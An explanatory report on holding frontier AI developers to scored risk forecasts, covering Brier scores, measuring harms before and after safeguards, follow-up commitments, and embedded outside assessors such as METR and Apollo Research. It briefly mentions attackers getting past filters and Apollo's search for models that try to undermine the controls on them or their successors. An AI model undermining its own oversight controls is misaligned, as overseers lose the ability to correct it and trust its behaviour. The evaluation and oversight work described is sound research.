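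The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how good such a forecast was. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the forecast event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Here the assessor gave an 80% chance to "fewer than 5", which didn't happen, so the score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. If reviewers had confirmed 3 cases, it would have been (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

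One bad score proves little, because a good assessor who says 80% should still be wrong one time in five. If she makes ten such forecasts, her average score would be 0.16 if eight of the events happen and 0.34 if five do, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% each time. Assessors also get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If an assessor believes the chance is 60%, she can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so and a worse score of 0.28 by claiming 80%.

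The score doesn't reflect the size of the error, so 12 cases and 1,200 cases both give 0.64. The assessor can reduce this problem by giving probabilities for several limits. If she had also given a 95% chance of fewer than 20 cases, that forecast would have scored 0.0025 with 12 cases, and readers would see that she had been roughly right about the scale.

Forecasts of rare harms get good scores almost automatically. In the invented set of 200 projects used earlier, 10 caused serious harm. An assessor who gave every project a 5% chance of harm would score 0.048, where lower is better. An assessor who gave 30% to the projects marked high risk and 2% to the rest would score only slightly better, at 0.041, even though these ratings would be far more useful to an inspector. A developer should therefore publish the score of a simple rival forecast alongside its own, as OpenAI's researchers did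 with their forecast of "no change".

Developers could easily abuse a system like this. A company that chooses its own forecasts can choose ones that are easy to meet, such as "fewer than 500 cases", and can leave out the harms it understands least. It could also confirm fewer cases by searching fewer conversations. Outsiders can limit this abuse by choosing some of the harms and fixing the search method in advance.

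Forecasts of catastrophe pose a harder problem, because nobody can score them in time for the score to be useful. Assessors could instead forecast things that testers can measure, such as how many novices will complete a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, or how many attackers will get past the filters in a month. Whether those results mean that an attack is likely would still be a matter of judgement, and the numbers could make that judgement look firmer than it is.

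### Separating the danger from the safeguard

At the American mines, most of the correct warnings were in the forecasts that left out the effects of safeguards. A developer should therefore report the risk before and after safeguards, and how much it expects each safeguard to reduce that risk.

Separate figures also help explain an error. Suppose the developer in the invented example had a filter that checks answers about medication and had forecast each step.

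| Per million conversations | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without the filter | 60 | 40 |
| Share of them that the filter stops | 92% | 70% |
| Harmful answers that reach users | 4.8 | 12 |

The developer overestimated the danger, and overestimated the filter's effectiveness even more. If the filter had stopped 92% of the 40 harmful answers, about 3 would have reached users, as forecast. A developer who saw only the last row might have retrained the model instead of improving the filter.

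Risk "before safeguards" is harder to define for a model than for a mine. An engineer can picture the same mine without its liner, but a model's training to refuse harmful requests is part of the model, so testers have to use a different version that customers never see. That version's results show roughly what a determined person could get by defeating the safeguards, but they are a poor estimate of what ordinary users would experience if one filter failed. Publishing the results may also help attackers identify which model is worth the effort, so for tests involving weapons it may be wiser to give the details only to a regulator.

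Developers also need to test whether their safeguards work, which the mines had not done. Anthropic already tests its filters. But people who want to defeat a filter keep looking for gaps and share what they find, so a good result before release may not last. A developer would need to repeat the test with new methods of attack and publish the date of each result.

Several safeguards together may also protect less than they seem to. If two filters each stop 90% of harmful answers, a developer might calculate that only 1% will get past both. That is right only if the filters fail independently. If every trick that defeats one also defeats the other, 10% will get through.

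### Follow-up agreed before release

Most of the Dutch projects required to carry out follow-up had not done so. Morrison-Saunders and Arts say follow-up typically becomes formal at approval, ideally as a legal requirement, and they recommend a dedicated team with its own funding. The timing makes sense because a developer has most reason to accept conditions while it still wants permission. For a frontier model, that means settling before release what the developer will measure, who will do it, when the results are due and what happens if a forecast fails. In the invented example, the developer might promise to restore the previous model if reviewers confirm more than 10 cases per million.

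The measure has to account for how much people use the system. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when American users raised the subject. Their software found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, an apparent sixfold increase. They then estimated the underlying numbers from OpenAI's published figures and other data on chatbot use.

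| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The total number of bad responses rose, but the rate per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues class this trend as "mitigating", although they stress that the label can apply even when harm is large and growing. A developer that had forecast a lower failure rate would have been right, even though public health officials would have had more bad conversations to worry about.

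These estimates are rough. They assume that people raise the subject equally often on every chatbot and that every chatbot fails as often as ChatGPT does. They also rely on OpenAI's own judgment of which of its responses were bad. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the figures, the "mitigating" label had a probability of only 59%. The method worked less well for deliberate misuse. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were "unclassifiable" because attackers don't report their failed attempts. Companies hold much better data on use, so they could replace most of these assumptions with counts.

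The main weakness of any plan made before release is that it covers only the harms its writers had in mind. Mengesha and colleagues say that their method will not identify new ways of causing harm. Public reports can help fill this gap. Dai and colleagues propose a standing system that collects individual complaints about one AI system and looks for patterns in them. Their model is the American system for reporting suspected vaccine side effects, in which officials investigate when they receive an unusual number of reports. They know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use. Because most people never complain, complaints can't show how often a harm occurs, but developers can use them to decide what to start counting.

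Assessors may also be able to use past incidents to decide what to watch for. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents and suggests the most relevant ones, five by default. An AI judge preferred its suggestions to those of a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons, and twenty-one people who tried it considered a wider range of risks. These tests concern whether an incident seems relevant to a product, so they don't show that similar harms later occurred. The researchers could begin to test this with the 755 products added to their data between November 2024 and June 2026, by checking which of them later caused harm and whether the tool had suggested an incident of that kind.

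Checking for harms after a model's release intrudes on privacy in a way that monitoring a mine does not. To count rare harms, a developer has to search a great many private conversations, including those in which people are most vulnerable. Software can do most of the reading, but people still have to confirm the cases. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer has no conversations to search.

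### Publishing the forecast with the outcome

American mines became safer after their owners had to report past safety results to investors, but cybersecurity warnings became less informative once companies gave them routinely. This suggests that forecasts should be published with their outcomes. A developer could open each system card with a table listing its forecasts for the previous model, what happened, and a score for each forecast. The table would take a page or two, and a company that always rated its models "low risk" would have to show whether those ratings had been accurate.

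But such a table would give lawyers useful evidence. In a case like the states' lawsuits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs could point out that a company had expected 5 cases per million and found 12. Selbst's prediction that companies will write more vaguely if they have to publish applies here, and a company might decide not to count at all. As a compromise, the developer could give dated forecasts to a regulator, which would publish only the scores. This would protect companies less if there were only a handful of them, because readers might easily guess whose score is whose, but it would still make forecasts hard to rewrite after the event.

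### Outsiders inside the companies

A developer has little to gain from finding harms it failed to predict, so someone without a stake in the result should compare its forecasts with the outcomes. But Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outsiders may lack access to critical information, while insiders may have conflicts of interest. Since autumn 2026, two developers have tried to solve this by letting outside assessors work on their premises.

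Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

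METR had already shown that access to a private report can reveal uncertainty that the public version leaves out. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have known how uncertain it was that the factor was below two. If Anthropic had published a probability for that claim, they could have known without private access.

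The same episode shows the limits of access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, a broader right than in the arrangement for the six staff. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that material had been removed, and say whether its findings depended on that material. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the missing material, Anthropic refused. Its head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), wrote that the information could help other developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Parliament therefore has to trust METR much as it once had to trust Anthropic, although METR doesn't profit from a reassuring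 answer.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo has six people at the company for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask for delays, but Apollo may publicly describe the conditions it worked under. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised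 in September.

Some doubt that such teams can act as a check at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR discloses the social ties. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but banks can't end that arrangement.

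Even a fully independent review may not reduce harm. Kim and colleagues tried their method for outside reviews on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They don't claim to have shown that a better process leads to better outcomes, which would require following many systems for years.

Embedded assessors could help supply that evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says outside assessments should concentrate on confirming or refuting developers' safety claims, and a forecast with a number and a date is such a claim. The assessors could record a developer's forecasts before release, check after 90 days whether the developer had searched for the harms as promised, and publish the forecasts' scores without revealing how the model works. This would take much less work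 than judging whether a model is safe, so a short-staffed team could probably manage it.

Assessors could score forecasts on fixed dates instead of waiting for model releases. This would cover forecasts about models that the public never sees, and a company couldn't avoid a bad score by releasing a new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, in a pilot that METR plans to repeat periodically. But the four companies took part voluntarily and approved which private information METR disclosed. To keep scoring a company that disliked the results, assessors would need a law guaranteeing their access.
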